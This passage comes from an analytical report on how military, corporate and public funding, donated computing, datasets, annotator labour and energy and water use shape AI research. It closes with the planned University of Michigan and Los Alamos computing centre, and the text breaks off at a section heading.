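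Widder and colleagues conclude that applicants improve their chances by fitting their proposals to military goals. That is plausible, but the calls for proposals cannot show how applicants did this. A neuroscientist could answer the fellowship call by adding a sentence about soldiers or by redesigning the whole experiment.

The calls also repeat an argument that Widder and colleagues label "one small problem", in which the writers praise a method, point out a weakness and ask for research to fix it. In 2011 they objected that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people. In 2021 they admired reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Both times they asked for more research, under conditions closer to those the military faces.

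It is unclear how much this shows, because almost any request for research has the same form. Funders avoid both hopeless problems and solved ones. A call for cancer research might praise a drug and then mention the tumours that resist it. Showing that the Pentagon uses the argument in a special way would require comparing its calls with civilian ones. The material for this already exists, since the original download included nearly 37,000 documents from other agencies.

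Researchers also influence the Pentagon. Around 2018, the writers of some calls complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), and several calls barred proposals that used it. By 2020 and 2021, the writers of other calls took its spread into military work for granted, while still listing serious weaknesses. New techniques tended to appear in the calls soon after they became popular in universities. In one social-science programme, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. So a call may closely match a group's work because the officials who wrote it had been reading that group's papers.

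The biggest limitation of the study is that calls record what funders want, which may differ from what researchers then do. Widder and colleagues did not examine the awards or the resulting papers, and they describe their analysis as indicative. Nor does it show what share of basic-research calls mention the battlefield. (Military money partly supports one of the three, Sireesh Gururaja, though not for this project. It evidently did not prevent the criticism.)

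A good next step would be to find a call for proposals whose wording changed and see whether the winners' research changed too. One candidate is the Vannevar Bush fellowship, whose neuroscience topic in 2016 included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. In later versions, the program asked for interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems. If the fellows' experiments shifted in the same way and those of similar neuroscientists did not, that would be strong evidence that the funder redirected the fellows' research.

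A funder can also change a field through the way it judges results. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) examines the history of language-processing research. Widder and colleagues cite its finding that the Pentagon changed the field's course and culture when it moved from patient funding to benchmarks, standard tests on which groups compete for the best score. A reviewer could easily miss this kind of change, because a group may keep its topic for years and still drop every idea that is unlikely to raise its score before the next report.

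### Papers with company money

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) looked for effects of company funding on who cites whom. They analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders from each paper's acknowledgements. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 per cent of the papers had company funding, 51 per cent had public or non-profit funding, and the rest had no funding on record. The company-funded share grew from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

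These are minimum figures, because acknowledgements are often incomplete. The data also end in 2022, so they exclude the boom that followed ChatGPT's release that year.

| Funding on record | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Share of references to the ten leading fields | Average age of cited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 77% | 4.8 years |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 75% | 4.9 years |
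| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 72% | About 5 years |

Company-funded papers clearly get more citations, but the correlation between funding type and citations is only 0.133. The square of that figure is the share of the variation in citations that funding type accounts for, just under 2 per cent. The paper gives 13.3 per cent, which is the correlation itself written as a percentage. The correlation is small despite the large difference in medians because citation counts vary enormously within each group. Knowing who funded a particular paper therefore does little to help predict its citations.

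The study's comparison of citation impact is also misleading. Gnewuch and colleagues report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of publicly funded papers and 2 per cent of those without funding. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. It was 570 for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. The percentages are not comparable because, in effect, a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a publicly funded one needed 893.

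The "insularity" in the title means a preference for citing papers with the same kind of funding. Gnewuch and colleagues calculated what share of the references in company-funded papers went to other company-funded papers, then subtracted the average share across the three groups (company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded). The difference was 2 percentage points. It was larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers, so company-funded research was the least insular by this measure. Company-funded papers drew on a narrower range of fields and on work that was about three months newer, but these differences are also small.

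Selection could explain all of these results, because companies have good reason to support groups that already publish well-cited work on subjects they care about. Some company-funded papers also introduce tools that many others use and cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning library. To find out whether funding redirected research, somebody would have to follow the same groups from before their first company grant until some years after it.

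### Kuipers's case against military money

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist now at the University of Michigan, takes no military money and explains this in his essay *Why don't I take military funding?* Early in his career he studied cognitive maps, the mental pictures people use to find their way around. He found that the only agency interested in funding it wanted to build smart cruise missiles, so he switched to AI in medicine.

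Kuipers argues partly that military money gradually redirects researchers. In *Make Robots Not War* (The Village Voice, 2003), he described seeing this happen to colleagues. The first grant pays for research that nobody would object to. When it comes up for renewal, the researcher has students to support, and the programme officer asks only for a military example in the proposal. At the next renewal, money for pure research is running low, but the officer can pay for an application the military needs. Before long the researcher is visiting commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, "you have become a different person from the one you were previously."

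The story plausibly describes how relabelling turns into redirection, which is a good reason to record any relabelling that a review finds. But Kuipers doesn't name or count the colleagues, and nobody would tell such a story about a researcher who relabelled one proposal and went no further. Comparing the proposals for successive renewals of the same grant would be a fair test, because any drift should show up in them.

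Civilian funders can apply the same pressure as the armed forces. A health agency can ask for something more useful when a grant is up for renewal, and a laboratory with students to pay will find it just as hard to refuse. Kuipers's switch to medicine shows that funding can change a researcher's topic even when they turn it down.

Kuipers has another reason for refusing military money, one that does not depend on redirection. He told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that the military funds some "virtuous" research, but that refusing all its money sends a clear message, which he called a "testimony". Evidence about whether funders shape research cannot refute this argument, because the message would be the same even if military money had never changed a project. For the same reason, a committee cannot use the argument to learn anything about the project it is reviewing.

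Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who also refused military money, kept a note on his bulletin board with an argument adapted from the philosopher John Passmore: scientists who accept money from the Navy's research office are cheating if they know their work will be useless to it, and must take responsibility for the outcome if they know it will be useful. This is a strong objection to relabelling, but a weaker one to open-ended research, where the funder may know that the work might not prove useful. The Village Voice also quotes Tony Tether, then director of DARPA, who called it exciting to work on technologies "whose exact military uses are not clear".

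### The case for military money

Some defenders reply that the military was a patient funder that left researchers alone. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a long-standing critic of American wars, worked in a Pentagon-funded laboratory at MIT. In a 2016 conversation quoted in Science and Revolution's *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, he also said that the military "didn't care what you were doing", and that it channelled taxpayers' money into the industries of the future.

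The early history of ARPA partly supports this, since its terms were loose until around the time of the Mansfield Amendment. But the later move to benchmarks shows that a funder can become less patient, so a grant in 2026 may not come with the freedom of one in 1965. The milestones and review dates in the agreement are much better evidence of how much freedom the researchers have.

Research may have military value to its funder even when a reviewer finds no sign that the funder redirected it. As an undergraduate, the physicist Douglas Osheroff joined an Air Force project that observed the centre of the Milky Way in infrared light. The observations were valuable to astronomy, and they also served the Air Force, which wanted a map of the bright background so that it could pick out incoming missiles. Osheroff told The Village Voice that there was nothing wrong with such research.

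National defence is a more direct argument. In the early 2000s the American Physical Society (APS) credited the Pentagon's long-term basic and applied research with laser-guided weapons, satellite positioning, stealth materials and night vision. It argued that American technology had helped win three conflicts with few American deaths and relatively few direct civilian casualties. This list of successes leaves out the failures and does not show what civilian agencies would have achieved with the same money. The argument also depends on research reaching the battlefield, so anyone who relies on it cannot also claim that basic research has nothing to do with weapons.

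Bryson avoids that contradiction by accepting that the research would be useful to the military. Bryson argues that American planners made mistakes that killed many Afghans and Iraqis, and that a better understanding of how behaviour varies between cultures might have prevented some of those mistakes. On this view, the military's interest is a reason to do the research. Bryson still concedes that the military-industrial complex helps decide how much money each discipline gets, and that this may distort basic research.

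The best economic evidence comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025), a study of whether government research money replaces private spending or attracts more. It covers industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, so a simple comparison would suffer from selection bias. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects. For example, many governments raised such spending sharply after 2001.

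Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research in an industry or firm raises privately funded research there by 5 to 6 per cent. For example, if the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million of public money would attract $10 million to $12 million more from companies. For defence research alone, the think tank ITIF (2019) puts the equivalent rise at 4.3 per cent, citing an earlier version of the study. Moretti and colleagues also found that the additional private research raised productivity, and that companies in the same industry abroad spent more on research too.

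The study is good evidence against the claim that military research crowds out private research. It is weaker support for spending the money through the Pentagon, because it does not show that a health or energy agency would have attracted less private research with the same sum. It covers industries and firms, so it may not apply to a university laboratory. It also measures how much research companies pay for, not what the research is about. If companies put their own money into subjects the military already funds, the economic benefits could grow while more research is redirected towards those subjects.

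## Counting the computing, data and labour that budgets leave out

A research group can do expensive work on a small budget if others supply what it needs. A chip company may lend it computing time, and students at another university may run its experiments for free. In-kind support is help given as computing, data, equipment, software or staff time instead of money. A reviewer who only adds up the grants can overlook the project's most important supplier.

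It helps to draw up an inventory of everything the group uses without paying the full price. Each item needs its own line, with the supplier's name and answers to the questions in the table.

| Item | What is its market value? | What are the terms? | Could the work continue without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time and cloud credits | Rental price on the date of the gift | Expiry date; whose machines the group must use | Could the group rent the same chips or get time on a public machine? |
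| Access to closed models | Public price of the same number of requests | Limits on testing or publishing; notice before the company retires a model | Would a downloadable model do the job? |
| Datasets | Licence fee, or the cost of collecting the data again | Permitted uses; what the people recorded agreed to | May the group keep and use its copy? |
| Robots and sensors | Purchase or rental price, plus repairs | Loan or gift; who controls software updates | Would the software run on another maker's machine? |
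| Annotators (people who label data) | Hours worked, at a fair local wage | Who employs them; what they know about the purpose | Could the group label a smaller set itself? |
| Staff lent by companies | Salary and overheads for the time spent | Who owns the results; whether the employer reviews drafts | Does anyone else understand their part? |

The group should fill in the inventory itself, because it has the contracts. An outsider has to start from published papers.

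### A worked example: RoboArena

RoboArena is a system for comparing robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, describe how evaluators at seven universities ran two policies on the same task, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. Their acknowledgements are unusually full, and sort into these types:

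| Type of support | Who gave it |
|---|---|
| US military grants | Office of Naval Research (three grants), DARPA (two), Army Research Laboratory |
| US civilian grants | National Science Foundation (three) |
| Foreign public money | National Research Foundation of Korea, Canada's natural sciences council, Quebec's research fund |
| Company money | Amazon Science Hub, Toyota Research Institute |
| Charity | CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation |
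| Computing | Digital Research Alliance of Canada, the Mila institute in Montreal, NVIDIA |
| Hardware | A fund of the Canada Foundation for Innovation |
| Unclear | "RAI", with no explanation |

Even this list has errors that could make a search fail. One Navy grant number runs into the letters "NSF", and the next entry starts with "NFS". The list also calls the hardware fund the "John Edwards Leadership Fund" instead of the John R. Evans Leadership Fund.

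The acknowledgements give no amounts or conditions. Except for the computing and hardware, they do not show which part of the work each supporter supported, so the Navy might have paid for a student, a robot or a professor's summer salary.

The rest of the paper gives some details missing from the acknowledgements. NVIDIA is acknowledged only as a supplier of computing, but four of the authors work there, and all four were among the six people who built the simulated test environments. Atreya and colleagues used two closed OpenAI models to sort the tasks and write reports on each policy's strengths. OpenAI is not listed as a supporter, so the group may have paid the normal price.

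The project could not have continued without free material that is missing from the table of supporters. All seven policies started from one of two downloadable models, PaliGemma from Google and π0 from the start-up Physical Intelligence, and were trained on DROID, an open dataset of robot movements that many universities collected together. The project would have lost little without the OpenAI models, which wrote the reports, because the rankings came from the evaluators' choices.

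Other robotics papers disclose their support better. *STARS* (Tsoi, Munje and colleagues, 2026), which aims to help robots understand how people move around one another, lists the funders of its two laboratories at the University of Texas at Austin separately. The Navy, the Army and Lockheed Martin support one laboratory, while the other names only the National Science Foundation. The paper also discloses that one author has a paid post at a Sony company and that the university approved the terms. Its computing came from a public centre, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, but a gift from NVIDIA made that possible.

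Funders' conditions are the hardest part to find. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, tested augmented-reality glasses for people working alongside a search-and-rescue robot, with money from DARPA, the Army, Meta and Cisco among others. In a note, they add that the paper "has been approved for public release", so somebody evidently had to clear it, but they do not say who, or whether that person asked for changes.

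### Pricing a gift of computing

Suppose a company gives a laboratory 10,000 accelerator-hours, enough to run eight accelerators non-stop for 52 days. An accelerator is a chip for AI computing, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The table shows what the gift would be worth on NVIDIA's H100, an older but widely used chip, at rates from Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. The earlier Nebius rate comes from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

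| Rate for one H100 | Per hour | 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, interruptible, lowest price | $0.79 | $7,900 |
| Nebius, on demand, until 30 September 2026 | $3.85 | $38,500 |
| Nebius, on demand, since 1 October 2026 | $4.50 | $45,000 |
| AWS, reserved in advance in the US, before its October 2026 update | $5.19 | $51,900 |

The best entry for the inventory is $45,000, with the date and source beside it. The interruptible rate is much lower because the provider can take the chips back, so it is a fair price only if the gift carries the same risk. The price also depends on the type of chip, and the same number of hours on the newer B200 would cost $85,000 at Nebius's on-demand rate.

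These figures will soon be out of date. Rental prices rose by 35 per cent for the H100 and 160 per cent for the H200 between January and the autumn of 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. S&P Global Energy has begun publishing daily reference prices for four NVIDIA chips, which should make valuations easier to defend.

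The date can even decide whether a university has to report a gift of computing. At Nebius's rates, 60,000 H100-hours from a foreign company would have been worth $231,000 in September and $270,000 in October, and the threshold for US foreign-gift filings is $250,000.

Market value measures what the laboratory saved, which may be far more than the company gave up, since lending chips that would otherwise stand idle costs little. Universities subsidise computing as well. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a Chinese market report, gives an internal price of 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer-grade GPU at one university, compared with 1.92 yuan from a commercial platform. SMM warns against comparing the two directly, because the university's costs and subsidies differ. But a budget that uses the internal price understates what it would cost anyone else to repeat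 the work.

### Why universities accept company computing

Most academics have very little computing power of their own. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. To match the illustrative gift of 10,000 GPU-hours, that researcher would have to run all four GPUs day and night for 104 days. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none from a university.

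It is less clear how much this harms academic research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but well-equipped groups may have other advantages. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, makes a similar point.

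The gap matters more when academics want to check companies' claims about their own systems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) asks whether universities can still do this without depending on the firms they are evaluating. A laboratory that tests a company's model for dangerous abilities using that company's computing credits has a conflict of interest, because reporting bad results could put the credits at risk.

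The main public alternative in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024. GovExec (2026) reports that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. In September the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas centre, and the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators.

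The award is useful, but it does not close the gap. It pays for running and coordinating the resource and cannot be spent on research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if it could be spent on computing, $7 million a year would rent only about 178 H100s around the clock at Nebius's on-demand rate. NAIRR also still lacks permanent authorisation in law.

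Access to public machines is also uneven. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on the national academic systems that came before NAIRR.

NAIRR relies on both public and private support. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft. If an applicant writes "NAIRR" in the inventory, the reviewer should ask which partner supplied the resource.

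There is a good case for company support. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) says that commercial clouds can meet the needs of leading research but tend to be "prohibitively expensive" for academics. Without a company's gift, a group with four GPUs would often have to settle for a much smaller project. If universities refused all such gifts, companies would do more of this research alone, and outsiders would probably see less of it.

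Companies also contribute expertise. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite large AI models. After allowing for acknowledged funding, papers with at least one company author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to modify or build on a model, against a baseline of about 13 per cent. The difference may reflect engineering know-how that a grant does not buy, or company researchers may join projects that were going to build on a model anyway.

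### Credits and hardware are different gifts

Cloud credits and donated chips may have the same market value, but credits work only on the supplier's platform. A laboratory can run any model it likes on a donated chip, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that papers acknowledging company credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to use an open-weight model, while those acknowledging donated hardware or time on a supercomputer were 1.1 points more likely to. The baseline was about 82 per cent. Credits made no detectable difference to whether researchers used or modified AI models at all.

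The evidence that credits steer researchers towards closed models is suggestive at best. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits, and 44 per cent of all the papers had no funding section. About half of the difference in closed-model use disappears after allowing for model size. In the papers with complete data on authors' countries, the difference shrinks to 1.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers who already wanted a closed model also had more reason to apply for credits.

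If a group relies on a closed model, the company can change or retire the model halfway through a study, and then nobody can repeat the first half. Researchers on free accounts are worse off, because the provider can restrict or end their access at any time, as *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Open-weight models avoid this problem but are easier to misuse.

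### Datasets that outlive their purpose

A reviewer should ask about the data a project will release as well as the data it uses, because the makers of a public dataset have little control over who trains on it.

Brainwash, a well-known example, is a dataset of nearly 12,000 images of customers, taken from a webcam in a San Francisco café in 2014. Stanford University hosted it for research on detecting people in crowds. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey, whose MegaPixels project traced the later uses of such datasets, found that researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology had used the images to improve object detection.

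Harvey found a similar history at Duke University, where eight cameras had filmed about 2,000 students walking around campus. Researchers from SenseNets and SenseTime, two Chinese companies that sold surveillance technology, used the footage in a 2018 paper on recognising the same person across several cameras. These papers show that the data reached military and surveillance researchers, but not that any weapon or police system relied on it.

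Stanford and Duke withdrew the datasets in 2019, but this did not remove existing copies. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined about 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of people, including Duke's, and found that researchers kept using withdrawn data, partly through new datasets made from it.

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, linked computer-vision papers to the patents that cite them. They found five times as many papers connected to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s. A patent citation is weak evidence about any single paper, since an inventor may cite work without using its data or building anything. But the increase makes it hard for a laboratory that films people to call surveillance an unforeseeable use.

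The reviewer needs the licence for any data the project brings in and a description of what the people recorded agreed to. For data the project will release, the cheapest precaution is to collect less. A team that wants a robot to avoid pedestrians may need their positions but not their faces, and if it doesn't record faces, nobody can use its data to train a face-recognition system.

### The people who label the data

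Annotators, who in universities are often students, draw boxes around vehicles, transcribe speech and judge whether a robot finished its task. RoboArena credits 17 people with running evaluations and thanks five more for helping. Including the extra runs that checked the rankings, the project needed 4,284 robot trials. Assuming five minutes each, that is 357 hours of work, and a budget that listed only grants and equipment would leave out most of it.

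RoboArena also uses credits to sustain this labour. Anyone who runs a comparison for somebody else earns a credit towards a test of their own policy. This exchange between laboratories seems fair, but the hours they spend on evaluations should still be counted in the inventory.

When a company supplies the annotators, the labour is harder to see because the research group may know only the price per image. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google had used workers from Figure Eight, a crowd-work company, to label images for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage. Some people on the platform earned as little as $1 an hour. The workers had no way of knowing they were helping to build military technology, so they could not refuse.

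The contract price is also a poor guide to what workers earn. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to pay the outsourcing company Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a safety filter. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. An inventory based on the contract would have overstated their pay at least sixfold. Sama had overheads to cover, but a reviewer needs both numbers to judge whether its share was reasonable.

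Ethics committees may miss how data annotators are treated, because they usually look at the people a project studies, and annotators count as suppliers. A funder can use the labelling contract to require the company to disclose take-home pay and to tell workers who the client is and what the data is for. Workers should also be able to turn down military tasks without losing other work. If a group cannot find out who labelled its data, it should write "unknown" in the inventory instead of leaving the entry out.

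## Estimating energy, water and other costs

Training an AI model uses electricity and water, but a grant budget may omit both if the university or a cloud company pays for them. A reviewer can estimate both before the project starts, using a few figures from the data centre. The estimate will be rough, but good enough to tell a project that uses as much power as a house from one that uses as much as a town.

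### The calculation

Two formulas cover energy and emissions:

- Energy = number of chips × average power per chip × hours × overhead factor
- Emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead factor, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. It accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide (CO2) that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply.

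Suppose a group trains a model on 64 chips for 30 days, or 720 hours. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the maximum for an NVIDIA H100, and the overhead factor is 1.2. The run uses 64 × 0.7 × 720 × 1.2, or about 38,700 kWh.

That estimate covers only the final run, the one the paper will describe. The group will first test settings, compare designs and restart runs that fail. If these trial runs use half as much energy as the final run, the total is about 58,000 kWh. At 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh, that is about 23 tonnes of CO2, or what the energy use of four or five American homes emits in a year.

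The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Energy (kWh) | CO2 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58,000 | 23 |
| Chips draw 0.6 kW on average | 50,000 | 20 |
| Overhead factor is 1.1 | 53,000 | 21 |
| Count the rest of the server as well as the chips (× 1.74) | 101,000 | 40 |
| Trial runs use 4.6 times as much as the final run | 217,000 | 87 |
| The grid is Sweden's, at 0.036 kg per kWh | 58,000 | 2 |

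The trial runs affect energy use most, and the grid affects emissions most. Both of the larger energy figures are based on recent measurements. If both apply, the project uses about 378,000 kWh, nearly ten times what the group would report for its final run. The cluster's log of chip-hours, including failed jobs, is therefore the most useful record to request.

The formula for water use multiplies energy by the litres per kWh that evaporate at power stations and, in some data centres, from cooling systems. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.29 litres per kWh for the power supply of a cluster in Texas and 3.10 for one in Iowa. At those rates, the example project would consume about 75,000 litres in Texas or 180,000 in Iowa, plus whatever the cooling system evaporates.

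Making the chips adds about 0.013 kg of CO2 per chip-hour by the same paper's estimate, or 0.9 tonnes for the example. That is small compared with 23 tonnes, but not compared with Sweden's 2. The estimate is weak because NVIDIA doesn't publish the footprint of its chips and the figure comes from an older study of a different model. It also assumes constant use for four years, so manufacturing emissions per working hour would double on a university cluster that stands idle half the time.

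### What measured projects used

The assumption that trial runs add half as much again comes from Morrison and colleagues' 2025 measurements. They trained the OLMo language models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. For each run, they logged the chips' power use on one server several times a second, then scaled the result up to all the servers. The final runs used 913,000 kWh, and 813 trial runs used another 459,000 kWh. Including chip manufacture, the work emitted 493 tonnes of CO2 and consumed 2.8 million litres of water. These are minimum figures because the team measured only the chips, not the rest of each server.

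*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), a follow-up on the newer Olmo 3 models, reports much higher totals of 12.3 million kWh, 4,251 tonnes of CO2 and 15.9 million litres of water. Unlike the earlier study, it includes energy used by the rest of the server, estimated with a factor of 1.74 from Epoch AI. Part of the total is rougher because the team generated training data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but judging by its arithmetic, it seems to have applied the Texas figures for carbon and water there too.

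Trial runs took 82 per cent of the chip-hours for Olmo 3, excluding data generation. The 2026 paper gives a figure of "~50%" of the total for the earlier models, but the 2025 tables put trial runs at a third of the energy, so the increase was steeper than the paper suggests. It attributes the increase to extra training stages, which each need their own experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because trial runs took 68.5 per cent even in pretraining, the first and largest stage.

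Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are another reason to distrust old estimates. After the training stages they shared, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took 17 times as much energy to finish as the version that answers directly. Most of that energy went on generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) each.

Most academic projects are far smaller than this. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reports that its main experiments used 71 kWh, about what an American home uses in two days. On Sweden's grid, that came to 2.56 kg of CO2.

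No leading company has published a comparable measured total for one of its largest models, so the last row below is an illustration. It assumes 50,000 chips drawing 0.7 kilowatts each for 100 days, with an overhead factor of 1.2.

| Project | Energy (kWh) | Multiple of the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Data-frugality experiments | 71 | 1 |
| The 64-chip example, with trial runs | 58,000 | 800 |
| OLMo models, 2025 | 1.4 million | 19,000 |
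| Olmo 3 models, 2026 | 12.3 million | 170,000 |
| Illustrative frontier run, without trial runs | 101 million | 1.4 million |

A full environmental assessment of the 71-kWh project would waste time. One line in the application is enough at that scale, and the committee can save its questions for projects that need thousands of chip-hours.

Robotics has few comparable measurements, but the same method works. RoboArena's robot trials took roughly 357 hours. If an arm, its cameras and a workstation together draw one kilowatt, the trials used about 357 kWh, less than 1 per cent of the energy used in the 64-chip training run. Training the robot policies almost certainly used far more, as did training the models they started from.

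### What developers do not disclose

Most developers publish figures for the final training run at most. Google's report on its Gemma models gives one emissions total without separating the models or the stages of training. Meta published more for its Llama models but assumed that the chips ran at full power throughout. Companies that keep their models closed typically publish nothing about energy, and unless outsiders know where a model was trained, they can't look up the carbon intensity of its electricity.

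Small projects can also have gaps in their energy estimates. The data-frugality paper leaves out the energy consumed by its use of ChatGPT because that figure is unknown. An academic group that sends thousands of requests to a closed model has the same gap and should disclose it.

Trial runs are the most serious omission. Morrison and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs account for only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing spending at three major AI companies. The estimate comes from financial disclosures and covers all of a company's research, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of a particular model. But it agrees with the Olmo 3 measurements closely enough that a reviewer should not accept a final-run figure as the cost of a project.

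Using a model after release can also produce more emissions than training it. Morrison and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model would match its training emissions after 1 billion to 21 billion requests, depending on how efficiently the operator grouped them. A popular product could reach that range quickly, but most research prototypes never will.

### The Michigan and Los Alamos computing centre

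People who live near a data centre can bear some of its costs without any say in what it does. The University of Michigan's planned centre with Los Alamos National Laboratory is a good case to study, because the two institutions have had to answer objections in public before building anything.

The university's regents approved the $1.25 billion project by 7 votes to 1 on 19 November 2026. Its site is in Ypsilanti Township, near the university's home city of Ann Arbor. Los Alamos would use about 90 per cent of the capacity and the university about 10 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *U-M Regents approve "research computing center" in Ypsilanti Township* (2026). (The university holds the station's broadcasting licence.)

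The University of Michigan promotes the centre with examples such as brain-tumour surgery and drug discovery. It describes the nuclear work as modelling that keeps the existing stockpile safe and reliable without live tests. Grasso (2026), then the university's president, and the laboratory's director wrote to Debbie Dingell, the area's representative in Congress, that the research could also serve the laboratory's core mission of providing "nuclear deterrence options for the U.S. military". Defense Daily's *Proposed UMich Data Center Would Support Los Alamos Nuclear Weapons Research*, citing the student newspaper, reports that a deputy director of Los Alamos called nuclear weapons research a big part of the planned mission.

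The medical examples therefore mainly describe the university's tenth of the machine. Los Alamos also does civilian work, such as modelling wildfires and the spread of disease, but neither institution has said how much of its share such work would use.

#### Power and water

The centre would start at about 50 megawatts and grow to 100. At a constant 50 megawatts, it would use 438 million kWh a year. In about ten days, it would use as much energy as the whole Olmo 3 project. The university says it will pay for a dedicated substation so that residents' electricity rates don't rise, and that it has solar contracts to cover the centre's "academic energy needs".

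If "academic" limits the contracts to the university's share of the electricity, and that share is 10 per cent, about 394 million kWh a year is left uncovered. Generating that electricity at the earlier example's 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh would emit roughly 158,000 tonnes a year. The real figure depends on Michigan's grid, how hard the machines run and any clean power Los Alamos buys.

In January the project's leader, Steven Ceccio, said the centre could use up to 500,000 gallons (1.9 million litres) of water a day (Planet Detroit, 2026). By July the university was exploring a closed-loop cooling system, which Grasso said would drastically reduce or eliminate that amount. This would benefit the township, but it would not reduce the water that power stations consume. At the Texas rate of 1.29 litres per kWh, a 100-megawatt centre would account for about 3.1 million litres a day at power stations,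 more than Ceccio's maximum for the site.

The local utility may not supply the cooling water. Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* records that the utility voted in April for a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer services to data centres and AI computing facilities.

#### Who pays

The university says it will contribute $220 million and arrange financing for another $630 million, Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) will contribute $300 million, and the state of Michigan will provide $100 million. The Los Alamos share, nearly a quarter of the total, is uncertain. Truthout's *Critics Call Michigan Data Center a "Trojan Horse" for Nuclear Research* quotes a letter of 8 October in which Grasso told Dingell that "LANL has made no commitment of funds". It also quotes a laboratory spokesperson who said the classified centre was not in the budget plans of the laboratory's parent agency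 for later years.

Even the reported cost of the approved project varies. *U-M Board of Regents votes to proceed with Ypsi Township research computing* (WEMU, 2026) gives $450 million for the first phase, while *University of Michigan regents approve $785 million Los Alamos computing center project* (Allnutt, 2026) gives $785 million. A reviewer should ask for the regents' resolution and the agreement with Los Alamos before relying on any of these figures.

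Rohde argues that the university's $850 million in contributions and financing will dwarf its support for all other research, which was $699 million of its own money in fiscal 2025. The comparison is unfair because it compares the cost of a building that will last for decades with a single year's spending. Also, three-quarters of the $850 million is financing, which the university might recover from Los Alamos in rent. But if Los Alamos never signs, the university could have to pay much more of the cost itself.

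The township gets little in return for hosting the centre. The university pays no property tax on its land and does not have to follow local zoning. It plans to set aside $5 million for community projects, 0.4 per cent of the centre's cost.

#### Secrecy and objections

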